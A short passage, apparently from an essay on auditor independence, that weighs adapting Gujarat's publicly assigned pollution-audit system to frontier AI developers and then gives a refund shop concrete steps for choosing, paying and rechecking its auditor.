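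In a closer copy of the Gujarat system, developers would pay into a common fund, and a public body would assign the auditors and pay them from it. A second team would then rerun some of the tests and reread some of the logs. This would be harder than auditing pollution. Gujarat had several dozen audit firms to choose from, while few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and some of those depend on developers for access or funding. Trade secrets would also limit who could reread the logs. Nobody has tried such a system on AI developers, so the size of the effect in Gujarat can't be used to predict how well it would work for them.

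The refund shop can copy most of it next month. Its finance department, rather than the head of customer service, should choose and pay the auditor. The auditor should draw the sample directly from the payment ledger, and a second person should recheck one in five cases without knowing the first verdict.
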